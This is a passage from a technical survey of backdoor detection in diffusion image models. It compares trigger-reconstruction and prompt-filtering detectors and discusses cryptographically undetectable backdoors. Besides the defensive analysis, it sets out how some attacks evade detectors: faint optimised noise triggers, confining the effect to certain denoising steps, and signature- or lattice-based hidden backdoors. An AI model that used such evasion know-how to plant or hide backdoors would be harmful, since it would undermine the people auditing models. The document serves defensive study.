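At the first denoising step, a triggered input is simply the trigger plus Gaussian noise. If we average the network's predictions over many noises, the noise cancels and a multiple $\lambda$ of the trigger remains. Elijah therefore searches for the pattern $\tau$ that minimises

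$$L(\tau) = \Big\|\,E_{\epsilon}\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\big] - \lambda\tau\,\Big\| .$$

Suppose the trigger has a value of 1 at one coordinate, and the network receives noises of 0.5 and −0.5 there and predicts 1.0 and 0.0. The average prediction is 0.5, which matches $\lambda = 0.5$.

An and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.5$ by trying values from 0 to 1 and keeping the one that detected backdoors best. That value is correct for BadDiffusion, whose training target adds about half the trigger to the noise at the first denoising step. In TrojDiff, the network predicts the plain noise, so $\lambda$ should be 0. In VillanDiffusion with a deterministic sampler, the added trigger term is twice as large as in BadDiffusion, so $\lambda$ should be about 1.

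Another weakness of the loss is that an all-zero pattern also brings it close to zero on any model, because the average prediction for clean noise is about zero. The result therefore depends on where the search starts and when it stops. The search used by An and colleagues starts from random values and makes at most 100 updates.

#### Removing the unknown multiple

Mo and colleagues avoid having to choose $\lambda$. They add the same candidate pattern to two different noises, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and compare the network's two prediction errors. If $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$ are the resulting inputs, the loss is

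$$L(\tau) = \Big\|\big(\epsilon_\theta(x^{(1)},t)-\epsilon_1\big) - \big(\epsilon_\theta(x^{(2)},t)-\epsilon_2\big)\Big\| - \eta\,\|\tau\| .$$

Suppose the trigger value is 2 and the network adds half of it to each prediction. For noises of 0.3 and −0.7, it predicts 1.3 and 0.3. Both errors are 1.0, so their difference is zero, as it would be for any other multiple of the trigger. A clean network has never trained on shifted noise, so its errors will generally vary with the noise. The last term, with a small weight $\eta$, rewards larger patterns so that the search doesn't settle on a pattern of zero.

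The search starts at the noisiest steps, where the unknown target hardly affects the input, so random noise can replace the target. Mo and colleagues then run ten sampling steps with the candidate trigger to get an approximate target, which they use to refine the trigger. On CIFAR-10 the search took 11 to 24 minutes, less than 1% of the time it takes to train the model.

A third method, PureDiffusion, uses more of the denoising process. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, apply a loss like Elijah's to the first 50 denoising steps, with a separate multiple for each step. They then refine the result with a two-noise loss much like TERD's. But they calculate the multiples from the attack's formulas, so the defender has to know or guess which attack to look for. When the defender can't see the model's noise schedule,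 they estimate the multiples by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the suspect model.

#### Searching through the finished images

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) searches for a pattern that makes the finished images resemble each other, without assuming anything about how the trigger appears in the predictions. A pretrained image encoder turns each image into a list of features, and the search adjusts the pattern to make those features as similar as possible across a batch.

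Clean models also have patterns that do this. Jiang and colleagues call these natural triggers and observe that they usually produce plain colours, noise or pictures that make no sense to a person. They therefore penalise images with unusually high or low entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. Without this penalty, detection accuracy fell from 100% to 65% on BadDiffusion and from 97% to 51% on VillanDiffusion. However, an attacker could exploit the penalty by choosing a target that looks like the output of a natural trigger, such as a plain black image.

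### From a pattern to a verdict

Each search returns some pattern even if the model is clean, so the defender must decide whether the pattern is a real trigger. A pattern can activate the backdoor without matching the attacker's trigger. An and colleagues found that reconstructed triggers usually differed from the originals, and Truong and Le found that the reconstructed trigger activated the backdoor more reliably than the original in nearly half of their test scenarios.

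Elijah generates 16 images with the pattern and calculates two scores. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of images, so a low value means the images are alike. The total variation score adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which are large in noisy images. A backdoored model should produce nearly identical, clean-looking images and score low on both. A clean model usually produces varied or noisy images when given a false trigger.

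A random forest, which combines many decision trees, uses these two scores to classify a model as clean or backdoored. An and colleagues trained it on clean models and on models backdoored with a different attack from the one in the test. They also tried simple thresholds that need only clean models for calibration.

The uniformity score relies on the backdoor having a single fixed target. TrojDiff can instead produce varied images of horses, which may look no more alike than a clean model's outputs. Mo and colleagues therefore test the pattern rather than the images. For each coordinate, they calculate the KL divergence between a Gaussian shifted by the pattern and a standard normal. If the shifted Gaussian has the same spread as the standard normal, the divergence is $r_i^2/2$. They then compute the mean and variance of these values over all coordinates.

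The test uses both the mean divergence and its variance across coordinates because triggers come in different shapes. A patch with a value of 1 at 588 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates has the same mean divergence, 0.096, as a tint of 0.44 at every coordinate, but the variance is 0.039 for the patch and 0 for the tint. A model counts as backdoored if either statistic is more than three standard deviations above its average for clean models.

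PureDiffusion combines the two kinds of evidence and flags a model if either test does. The tests have opposite weaknesses, as Truong and Le found in two special cases:

| Attack | Detected from images | Detected from the pattern | Detected by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different targets | 52% | 97% | 98% |
| Trigger limited to resemble Gaussian noise | 97% | 24% | 97% |

Diff-Cleanse uses only the images and flags a model if a cluster of near-identical images makes up at least half the batch. The similarity cutoff is 0.9 for fixed targets and 0.75 for class targets. A defender wouldn't know which cutoff to use, and the lower one may cause more false alarms on clean models that produce repetitive images.

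### Detection rates depend on who runs the test

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models and reported 98% to 100% accuracy for every attack. Later papers that used Elijah as a baseline got very different results.

| Evaluation of Elijah | BadDiffusion | TrojDiff | VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues: accuracy | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Jiang and colleagues: accuracy | 100% | 100% (fixed targets) | 50–100% |
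| Mo and colleagues: backdoored models caught / clean models passed | 52% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 62% / 3% |
| Truong and Le, standard triggers: backdoored models caught / clean models passed | 89% / 47% | 43% / 87% | 12% / 60% |

Mo and colleagues label their rates in an unusual way, and the table uses the most natural reading of their definitions. On that reading, Elijah flagged every model in their TrojDiff test, including the clean ones.

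Elijah's fixed multiple of 0.5 may explain part of the disagreement, since the worst results tend to come from VillanDiffusion, where that value is wrong for deterministic samplers. The choice of triggers and of training models for the random forest probably matters too. Mo and colleagues took all their backdoored training models from a single BadDiffusion setting, which is a hard test of how well a classifier generalises.

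The results on latent diffusion models are the most relevant to Stable Diffusion. Jiang and colleagues found that Elijah was 50% accurate on a latent model of faces, and that the triggers it reconstructed never produced the target. Diff-Cleanse was 100% accurate on these models, and its triggers always produced the target. Mo and colleagues also report perfect detection on latent face models with VillanDiffusion backdoors.

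The next table compares the methods. Its last two columns come from Truong and Le, who also tried harder triggers, such as road warning signs and a larger stop sign.

| Method | Models tested by its inventors (clean / backdoored) | Inventors' result | Backdoored models caught, standard triggers | Backdoored models caught, harder triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | 151 / 296 | 98–100% accuracy | 12–89% | 8–25% |
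| TERD | 100 / 120 | 100% of both kinds | 89–96% | 6–65% |
| Diff-Cleanse | 177 / 196 | 97–100% accuracy | – | – |
| PureDiffusion | 100 / 200 | See next columns | 100% | 76–98% |

The triggers that are harder to reconstruct are visible to a person, so reconstruction can fail even when nobody has tried to hide the trigger. When the trigger was a large stop sign and the target was a hat, the triggers reconstructed by Elijah and TERD never produced the target, while PureDiffusion's did so 69% of the time.

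Each method performs almost perfectly in its inventors' tests, but the older methods did much worse when other researchers tested them. The results on harder triggers are therefore probably a better guide to performance against new attacks than the inventors' figures. Other researchers have not yet tested PureDiffusion under equally hard conditions.

The false-alarm rates are also uncertain. An and colleagues held out about 30 clean models for testing, a fifth of their total. Even with no false alarms among 30 models, the true rate could be as high as 10%. TERD had none among 100, so its true rate could be as high as about 3%. If one model in a thousand on a public repository had a backdoor, a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate would flag about 30 clean models for each backdoored one.

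#### Using the trigger to repair the model

A reconstructed trigger can help remove the backdoor. An and colleagues retrain the model so that its predictions for triggered noise match a frozen copy's predictions for clean noise. The attack's success rate fell by 99% on average, and FID rose by about 3%. Ordinary retraining on 10% of the clean data left the backdoor intact.

In a shorter version of the repair, the attacker's trigger no longer worked after 20 updates, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target. An and colleagues solved this by adding ordinary training on clean images, which the suspect model can generate itself. A defender should therefore repeat the search after a repair, since testing the old trigger isn't enough.

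Jiang and colleagues use the reconstructed trigger to find the network channels that matter for triggered noise but not for clean noise. Removing 1% to 2% of the channels and retraining briefly reduced attack success by 78% to 100%, depending on the attack, and worsened FID by about 3 to 4 points. This often worked even when the reconstructed trigger activated the backdoor poorly. An imperfect search can therefore be enough to repair a model, if the defender has already decided that the model needs repair.

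### Triggers that the searches missed

An and colleagues tested two attacks designed to evade Elijah. One tried to suppress the shift at the first denoising step, and the other tried to start it one step later. Neither backdoor worked, which suggested that a noise trigger must leave the trace that Elijah detects. However, both attacks changed only the training, while later attacks also changed the trigger.

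*TooBad*, the 2026 attack paper that optimises the trigger, tests three defences against its own backdoors, those of *UIBDiffusion* (the 2025 attack with a nearly invisible trigger), and those of VillanDiffusion with an ordinary stop sign as the trigger. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each defence detected.

| Defence | VillanDiffusion | *UIBDiffusion* | *TooBad* |
|---|---|---|---|
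| Elijah | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| TERD | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| PureDiffusion | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Truong and Le wrote both *TooBad* and the PureDiffusion paper, so PureDiffusion's zeros are unlikely to come from a poor understanding of the method. The zeros for *UIBDiffusion* are less impressive because, in the same paper's experiments, its backdoor succeeded only 16% of the time at a 5% poisoning rate and 74% at 10%, and a backdoor that often fails is harder to find. *TooBad* succeeded at least 98% of the time at both rates, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

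These results seem to conflict with PureDiffusion's 97% detection rate for triggers limited to resemble Gaussian noise. The difference may be due to how faint the triggers were. When Truong and Le removed *TooBad*'s limit on the size of each trigger value, PureDiffusion caught every model again and TERD caught 77%.

The searches also failed badly at reconstructing the triggers. A trigger's *length* here means the square root of the sum of its squared values. A BadDiffusion trigger that adds 0.5 to 588 values has a length of about 12, and the limits stated in *TooBad* keep its triggers to a length of at most about 3.7 on CIFAR-10. The defences' reconstructions were about 40 away from the real triggers. An all-zero guess would have been far closer, because its distance from a trigger is the trigger's length.

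### How faint can a noise trigger be?

An attacker can't make a noise trigger arbitrarily faint, because ordinary noise would then set it off too. Let $L$ be the trigger's length and $A$ the probability that triggered noise produces the target. The model is in effect a statistical test that has to distinguish a Gaussian centred on the trigger from one centred on zero. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best possible test between two known distributions, the share $c$ of ordinary noises that produce the target must satisfy

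$$c \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(A) - L\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal's cumulative distribution function. This limit applies to any network and any training method, and it still holds if the sampler adds fresh noise. The table shows the smallest possible target share for a backdoor that works 98% of the time.

| Length of the trigger | Smallest share of ordinary noises that produce the target |
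|---|---|
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 700 million |

For a length of 3.7, the minimum is about 5%. If *TooBad*'s limits apply directly to the values it adds to the noise, roughly one ordinary image in 20 should be the target, and anyone who generated a hundred images would notice. A leak of that size would probably worsen FID, yet *TooBad* reports better FID scores than the other two attacks. The limits may instead refer to pixel values on a scale half as wide, in which case the length could be up to 7.4 and the leak negligible. Generating a few hundred images without the trigger and counting the targets would settle the question.

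This trade-off gives less protection on larger models. Under the same limits on individual values and the share of values that change, the maximum length grows with the square root of the array's size. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose array has 16,384 values, it would reach about 8.6, and the smallest possible leak would be less than one in a billion. Each value would change no more than on CIFAR-10, but the network would have many more values to combine.

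### Where these tests apply

Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion calculate gradients through the network, so they need the model's weights. Diff-Cleanse doesn't, because it uses the noise-adding formula to estimate how a change in the trigger would change the finished image. Its search requires only control over the starting noise and access to the resulting images, so in principle a customer of a hosted service could run it if the service accepted custom noise. The histogram test requires only the noise, but it is useful only to someone who receives noise from somebody else.

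All of these methods also assume that the trigger is in the noise, so prompt triggers need detectors of their own.

The triggers that TERD and PureDiffusion detect don't threaten proof of authorship, because the hash fixes the starting noise. A clean result from either method would therefore add little to the value of a certificate.

The backdoor that threatens the scheme responds to a pattern that ordinary noise contains about once in a million draws. The histogram test can't detect this pattern, because the noise is still a random Gaussian draw. If the pattern is a high average over 588 chosen values, those values are on average only about 0.2 higher than usual.

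A trigger search has a better chance in principle. Someone who knew the right direction could add a pattern of length 7 to the noise and activate the backdoor about 99% of the time, and Diff-Cleanse looks for this kind of effect. But a random starting pattern will almost never produce the target, so the finished images may not show how to adjust the pattern. Elijah's loss may not work either, because the attacker doesn't need to train the model on noise with a shifted mean. The published tests use attacks that add a trigger to the noise, mostly on small pixel models, so they don't show whether any of these searches could find a target this rare.

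## Can a backdoor be found from prompts, outputs and internal activity?

Tests on the starting noise can't find a trigger in the prompt. Most methods for detecting prompt triggers check one prompt at a time. They differ mainly in whether the inspector needs to see only the finished images, the network's internal activity, or a log of its noise predictions.

### Queries and images only

A customer of a hosted service can send prompts and look at the results. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for such a customer. It varies the input slightly and checks whether the outputs vary too.

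They justify this with a causal argument. In a clean model, different starting noise leads to a different image. A backdoor attack adds a second link between input and output, because the attacker both puts the trigger into the input and trains the model to respond to it with the target. This makes the attack a confounder, a common cause of the input and the output. Because of this second link, the target still appears if the noise changes but the trigger stays in place.

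For models that take only noise, UFID adds fresh Gaussian noise to the input with a weight of 0.01. For text-to-image models, it appends random phrases to the prompt, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer". A clean prompt about a kite should then give quite different pictures, while a prompt that triggers one fixed picture should keep producing it.

An image encoder turns each output into a list of features, and UFID computes the cosine similarity $s_{mn}$ of every pair of images. It treats the images as points in a graph and the similarities as weights on the lines between them. For $k$ images, the graph density is

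$$D = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{m<n} s_{mn} ,$$

which is half the average similarity. Four images form six pairs. If every pair has a similarity of 0.9, the density is 5.4 / 12 = 0.45, and if every pair has 0.5, it is 0.25. UFID flags the input when the density exceeds a threshold, which it sets from the similarities among images from about 20 clean inputs.

#### The Gaussian analysis

Guan and colleagues also analyse a simplified case in which clean and triggered outputs are both Gaussian, with variances $v_c$ and $v_b$. They argue that raising the variance of the input noise from 1 to $\rho^2$ divides both output variances by $\rho^2$. They then assume that $v_c - v_b \ge \rho^2$, so that after the perturbation

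$$\frac{v_c - v_b}{\rho^2} \ge 1 .$$

From this they conclude that triggered outputs lie closer together than clean ones.

The theorem mostly assumes its conclusion, because it starts from clean outputs that already vary more than backdoored ones. If $v_c = 5$, $v_b = 1$ and $\rho^2 = 2$, the value used in the proof, the perturbation reduces the gap from 4 to 2, which on this analysis makes detection harder. A value of 2 also means adding as much noise as was there originally, whereas a weight of 0.01 raises the noise variance only to 1.0001. The claim that the perturbation reduces output variance is also doubtful. If the images are Gaussian, a deterministic sampler stretches the starting noise, so wider noise gives more varied images.

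In the experiments on noise triggers, the clean outputs probably varied because of the sampler rather than the small change to the starting noise. The sampler was DDPM, which adds randomness and so gives different images even from identical starting noise. With DDIM, a 1% change in the noise would probably leave a clean image almost unchanged, and UFID would flag it. Someone testing a prompt on a deterministic sampler should therefore draw new seeds.

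#### Results

Guan and colleagues summarise performance with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Where the trigger is | Target | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (BadDiffusion) | One fixed picture | 1.00 |
| Noise (TrojDiff) | One fixed picture, or a class of images | 0.96–1.00 |
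| Prompt (VillanDiffusion) | One fixed picture | 0.94–0.96 |
| Prompt (altered text encoder) | Whatever fits one fixed description | 0.90–0.91 |
| Prompt (altered text encoder) | Black-and-white style | 0.87 |
| Prompt (personalisation) | A cat toy | 0.81–0.82 |

For prompt triggers, the AUC falls as the target leaves more of the picture free.

Despite these scores, UFID would reject many harmless prompts on a busy service where triggers are rare. On one of the two prompt datasets, 85% of the prompts it flagged were triggered, and it caught 84% of all triggered prompts. The test set had equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, so UFID must have flagged about 15% of the clean ones. If one prompt in a thousand contained a trigger, the service would reject about 175 harmless prompts for every triggered one it caught.

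Detection also depends on the image encoder. For VillanDiffusion on the Pokémon pictures, the AUC was 0.97 with one version of CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, but only 0.64 with an encoder trained to classify photographs.

#### Patches, objects and styles

UFID works only if triggered outputs are more alike than clean ones, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the case for BadT2I. When that attack turns motorbikes into bicycles, the bicycles are as varied as the motorbikes would have been, and the densities for clean and triggered prompts overlap almost completely.

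Their remedy is to add a second score for how poorly the image matches the prompt, as when the prompt says "motorbike" and the image shows a bicycle. With this score, the AUC was 0.94 for BadT2I's object backdoor, 0.90 for the patch backdoor and 0.86 for the style backdoor, based on 100 generated prompts for each. The remedy only works if the target contradicts the prompt. An image of a branded burger still matches a prompt for a burger. Naseh and colleagues' doctor backdoor hardly changed the match between image and prompt, so this score would not detect it.

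An attacker could also make a fixed target appear less often. Guan and colleagues tried training a model to respond to the trigger with a mixture of the target and ordinary images. UFID detected the backdoor less reliably as the share of ordinary images rose, but they consider the attack a failure because the average error against the target then exceeded 0.15, and a single image with that error looks nothing like the target. However, a mixture of perfect copies and ordinary images could produce the same average. If ordinary images had an error of 0.24, as in BadDiffusion's hat experiment, more than a third of the outputs could be perfect copies at an average of 0.15, which would be enough for many attackers.

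### Attention maps and neuron activations

Someone with access to the running network can look for the trigger's effect before the image is finished. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the cross-attention maps, which show where in the image each word of the prompt has its effect. In a clean generation, "kite" and "sky" have different maps, but a trigger can make all the words' maps look alike, which the paper calls assimilation.

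Its simpler test measures how far the words' maps lie from their average, and flags a prompt if the distance is unusually small. Suppose the picture has only two positions. If "kite" has the map (0.9, 0.1) and "sky" has (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each map is 0.57 away from it. If a trigger changes the maps to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), the distance drops to 0.07. The other test uses the covariance of the maps, which retains more detail about how they vary together, and classifies it with discriminant analysis. The classifier must be trained on labelled examples, so the defender needs some triggered prompts.

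Assimilation is plausible for a trigger that controls the whole image, but less so for one that only adds a patch in one corner, because the other words in the prompt still determine the rest of the image.

NaviT2I (2025), which Zhai developed with a partly different team after BadT2I, instead measures the influence of individual words. It hides parts of the prompt in turn and measures how much the network's neuron activations change at the first denoising step. Hiding a trigger should change them much more than hiding an ordinary word such as "clear". The test needs little computation because it uses only the first step. In one comparison it took about 7 runs of the network, while UFID took 200 to generate its four images. But the computation grows with the length of the prompt, and the test can miss a backdoor that hardly shows at the first step.

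For models that take an image as input, *DADet* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combines two signs of an attack: the denoising process departs from its normal course (divergence), and the outputs lose diversity (homogeneity). Like UFID, the homogeneity check misses backdoors with varied targets, so DADet has to rely on divergence to detect them. DADet also aims to catch adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to mislead a model, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

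### A log of the noise predictions

Providers may refuse to let an outsider inspect their network. *Backdoor Sentinel* proposes that they keep the weights private but share the noise predictions from each generation. For Stable Diffusion at 50 steps, this is about 820,000 numbers per image, which the model already computes to make the image.

The test rests on the observation that predictions normally change smoothly from one step to the next, while a trigger makes them jump at some point. If $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the prediction at step $t$ and $d$ the number of coordinates, the statistic is

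$$C_t = \frac1d\,\|\hat\epsilon_t - \hat\epsilon_{t-1}\|^2 .$$

The auditor first computes the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of this quantity at each step for 500 clean prompts. A new prompt counts as triggered if $C_t$ exceeds $\mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$ at any of the first 30 of the 50 denoising steps, where

$$k_t = 2.5 + 3.5\,\frac{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min}} .$$

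The limit is 2.5 standard deviations at the step where clean prompts vary most and 6 at the step where they vary least. If $\sigma_t$ ranges from 0.002 to 0.010, a step with $\sigma_t = 0.006$ has a limit of 4.25.

A fixed limit would be simpler, but it would flag more clean prompts as the number of monitored steps grows, because one violation at any step is enough. If the values were normal and independent, a limit of three standard deviations would flag 4% of clean prompts over 30 steps. With a 500-step sampler and 300 monitored steps, it would flag about a third of them. The varying limit is a practical fix, but it doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate.

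#### Attempts to evade the test

The test doesn't monitor the last 20 steps, so an attacker might try to confine the backdoor to them. *Backdoor Sentinel* trained BadT2I's patch backdoor on only those steps, and the backdoor never worked. When trained on only the earlier steps, it always worked, and the test classified 93% to 94% of prompts correctly. Late steps mostly settle fine detail, which may be why they can't add even a patch. The experiment doesn't cover targets that consist only of fine detail.

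The paper also describes a backdoored model trained with a penalty on changes between neighbouring predictions. As the penalty grew, detection got worse, but so did image quality, with and without the trigger. This penalty is broader than an attacker needs, because the changes only have to stay within the range for clean prompts. Penalising only the excess might reduce image quality much less.

Ordinary differences in settings can also make the test fail. Classifier-free guidance changes the size of the predictions, and the test's accuracy fell sharply when the clean baseline came from a different guidance scale. The auditor therefore needs a separate baseline for each scale.

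This arrangement assumes that someone other than the provider planted the backdoor. With a deterministic sampler, an auditor who has the starting noise could check that the logged predictions lead to the delivered latent. But many sequences of predictions lead to the same latent, so a dishonest provider could invent a smooth sequence that passes this check.

#### From a flagged prompt to a repair

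One prompt caught with a trigger can be enough to repair the model. *Backdoor Sentinel* has a language model write 100 longer versions of the prompt that keep the original wording, so the trigger survives even though nobody knows which part it is. It then generates pictures for these prompts with a different model that doesn't react to the trigger, and uses them to retrain the suspect model on the steps where the anomaly appeared. This took about three minutes on one graphics processor. Across four attacks, the average success rate fell from 85% to 1.5%, and FID on ordinary prompts barely changed (42.9 before, 42.4 after). Each model in the test had one backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a second one with a different trigger.

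### Comparing the detectors

*Backdoor Sentinel* tested four methods on the same five backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each test had 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the share of prompts each method classified correctly.

| Trigger → target | T2IShield (distance / covariance) | UFID | NaviT2I | Noise predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
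| Invisible character → patch | 51.6% / 50.9% | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| "I like this photo." → patch | 49.6% / 51.1% | 58.9% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| "beautiful dog" → zebra (EvilEdit) | 51.0% / 49.1% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| "mignneko" → picture of a hacker | 63.7% / 72.4% | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| "<dog-toy>" → dog toy (personalisation) | 53.1% / 59.1% | 66.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |
| Average | 53.8% / 56.5% | 64.5% | 75.1% | 86.1% |

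Every method does best on the fixed picture. UFID and T2IShield perform close to chance on the patches, as expected. UFID probably ran without its extra score for mismatched prompts, which raised the AUC for a patch to 0.90 in Guan and colleagues' own test. NaviT2I fails on the personalised dog toy because that backdoor barely disturbs the early steps and shows up later.

The zebra and dog toy results need more caution, because every triggered prompt in those two tests mentioned dogs and no clean prompt did. A detector could score above 50% just by reacting to animals, or to stripes. Running ordinary zebra prompts through the same test would show how many the detector flags, but *Backdoor Sentinel* doesn't report this.

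The zebra backdoor was also unreliable. In the paper's repair experiment, the trigger produced the target only 47% of the time. If the rate was the same in the detection test, a method that flagged every zebra and nothing else would have scored about 73%, close to the best method's 74.4%. A detector that looks for the target's effects may therefore be unable to score much higher.

An object backdoor is also hard to detect because the denoising can be normal in every way except that it doesn't fit the prompt. If the trigger "beautiful dog" worked exactly like "zebra", the noise predictions would be the same as for an ordinary zebra image. A detector that ignores the prompt's meaning can therefore find such a backdoor only if the trigger's effect differs from that of "zebra".

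Newer models are harder for both of the better methods. On SDXL, NaviT2I averaged 69% and the test on noise predictions 79% over the four attacks other than the fixed picture. On Stable Diffusion 3, where the paper could run only the two patch attacks, NaviT2I dropped to 51%. The test on noise predictions reached 81% there, but only after *Backdoor Sentinel* changed the statistic to compare neighbouring latents, because Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't predict noise directly.

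#### An outside benchmark

All the figures in the table come from the inventors of the winning method. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers a more neutral comparison. It covers nine attacks and four defences, and uses a multimodal language model to judge the images uniformly. The defences are T2IShield, Elijah, TERD and a method that slightly alters the prompt to try to break the trigger. The benchmark leaves out UFID, NaviT2I and DADet, so it can't confirm the ranking.

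According to Guan and colleagues, who quote the original figures, T2IShield caught 95% of the triggered prompts for VillanDiffusion, and 80% of its flags were right. For one of the text-encoder backdoors, it caught 85%, and 96% of its flags were right. The original evaluation covered only these two kinds of attack. Lin and colleagues found no assimilation in the attention maps of a model with an EvilEdit backdoor, which fits the 49% to 51% in the table. Assimilation therefore occurs with some backdoors but not all.

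T2IShield can also try to remove a backdoor by locating the trigger and editing its meaning out of the model. In one of Lin and colleagues' results, accuracy on clean prompts falls to zero after this treatment, which they don't explain. The editing step is a possible cause. When *Backdoor Sentinel* used one such editing method, FID on ordinary prompts rose from 39 to 129 for the invisible-character backdoor and from 36 to 112 for the zebra backdoor. An invisible character has no meaning of its own to remove, so the edit may damage everything else. But a fall to exactly zero could also be an evaluation error.

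### One prompt or every prompt

Resampling a single suspicious prompt works well if the backdoor's target appears often. If the prompt returns one fixed picture for half of all seeds, ten fresh images will contain at least two copies of it 99% of the time. Comparing the images with those from a trusted copy of the same model makes the result much more reliable.

This approach fails when the target is rare, even if the tester knows the prompt. In Ben's dispute with Ana, the adjudicator has the prompt, but only one starting noise in a million produces the photograph.

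The adjudicator also has the starting noise behind Ben's claim and could perturb it, as UFID perturbs inputs. Suppose the trigger again requires the average of 588 chosen noise values to be at least 4.8 standard deviations above zero, and Ben's noise has an average of 5.0 on the same scale. The adjudicator mixes Ben's noise with fresh noise, using weights of 0.7 and 0.71 to keep the variance at 1. The average in the mixture then has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so it exceeds 4.8 about 3% of the time. A hundred such mixtures would produce about three copies of the photograph, among pictures that have little to do with it. From a clean model, we would expect pictures that differ from Ben's to varying degrees but no exact copies, because half of the variance in each mixture is new. Nobody seems to have tried this test, which would need only a hundred images, compared with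 millions for ordinary sampling. It would fail for a trigger that doesn't survive such mixing.

Auditing a whole model is much harder, because the auditor has to find the trigger first. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Testing each token in an otherwise ordinary prompt, with four images per token, requires about 200,000 images, which take a little over two days to generate at one image per second. That is feasible, but UFID's false-alarm rate of 15% would leave the auditor with more than 7,000 harmless tokens to examine.

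| Length of the trigger | Possible triggers | Time with four images each, at one image per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 49,000 | 2.3 days |
| 2 tokens | 2.4 billion | 310 years |
| 5 tokens | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | $4 \times 10^{16}$ years |

The phrase "I like this photo." falls in the last row. NaviT2I's faster test would cut the 310 years to about 11, or six weeks on a hundred machines, but it makes no practical difference for longer phrases. Object backdoors are even harder to find this way. BadT2I's trigger, for example, has no visible effect unless the prompt also mentions a motorbike. Trigger reconstruction avoids having to try every phrase, but only for noise triggers.

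A service can avoid searching for the trigger by checking each prompt as it arrives, because anyone who uses the backdoor has to submit the trigger. Guan and colleagues intend UFID as this kind of filter, and they note that it leaves the backdoor in the model. Such a filter doesn't protect someone who downloads the weights and runs them without it. It also can't help someone decide whether to trust the model before anyone has used the trigger.

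## Could a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Existing detectors look for side effects of particular attacks, so a better detector might catch what they miss. But attackers can use cryptography to hide a backdoor in some networks so that finding it is provably as hard as a mathematical problem nobody knows how to solve efficiently. No published theorem of this kind appears to cover diffusion models. Even if one did, it wouldn't protect a forger from an adjudicator who knows the prompt and can generate enough images.

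### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a tester receives a model that comes either from an honest training procedure or from one that plants a backdoor. The tester knows both procedures, but doesn't know the attacker's secret key and has never seen a triggered input. The tester's *advantage* is

$$\big|\,P(\text{flag} \mid \text{backdoored}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{clean})\,\big| .$$

A backdoor is undetectable if every permitted test has an advantage close to zero. In the *black-box* version of the definition, the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. In the *white-box* version, the tester also has all the weights.

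A backdoor is *computationally* undetectable if no efficient test works, where "efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. It is *statistically* undetectable if no test works, however much computing power the tester has. This happens when the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored models' weights is small.

These definitions compare two randomized training procedures. They don't apply if the tester has a trusted copy of the same model, because the tester can then compare the two files.

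### The first constructions

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced these definitions and proved the first results, for classifiers with two possible answers.

Their black-box theorem applies to any such classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves as before. In their example, a bank uses the classifier to screen loan applications, and the last digits of the requested amount could carry the signature. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and altered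 classifiers disagree. However, someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check.

The white-box theorems cover networks with one hidden layer. In one theorem, each hidden unit computes $\cos(2\pi(g\cdot x + b))$, where $x$ is the input, $g$ is a random Gaussian vector and $b$ is a random offset. Training sets only the weights that combine the units. The attacker draws each $g$ so that its inner product with a secret key is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, for example from cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 to cos(2π × 0.6) = −0.81. This reverses the sign of every unit's output, which flips the classifier's answer.

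Telling these vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which much of modern cryptography relies. The attacker can leave the data and training algorithm unchanged and tamper only with the random numbers. But anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key.

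### A sparse direction in a trained classifier

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the white-box approach to trained image classifiers with many layers. Their attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. Each column of such a layer's weight matrix controls one output of the layer. For a selected column $w_j$, the clean comparison model and the backdoored model have

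$$\text{clean: } w_j + \eta_j, \qquad \text{backdoored: } w_j + \eta_j + \xi_j s .$$

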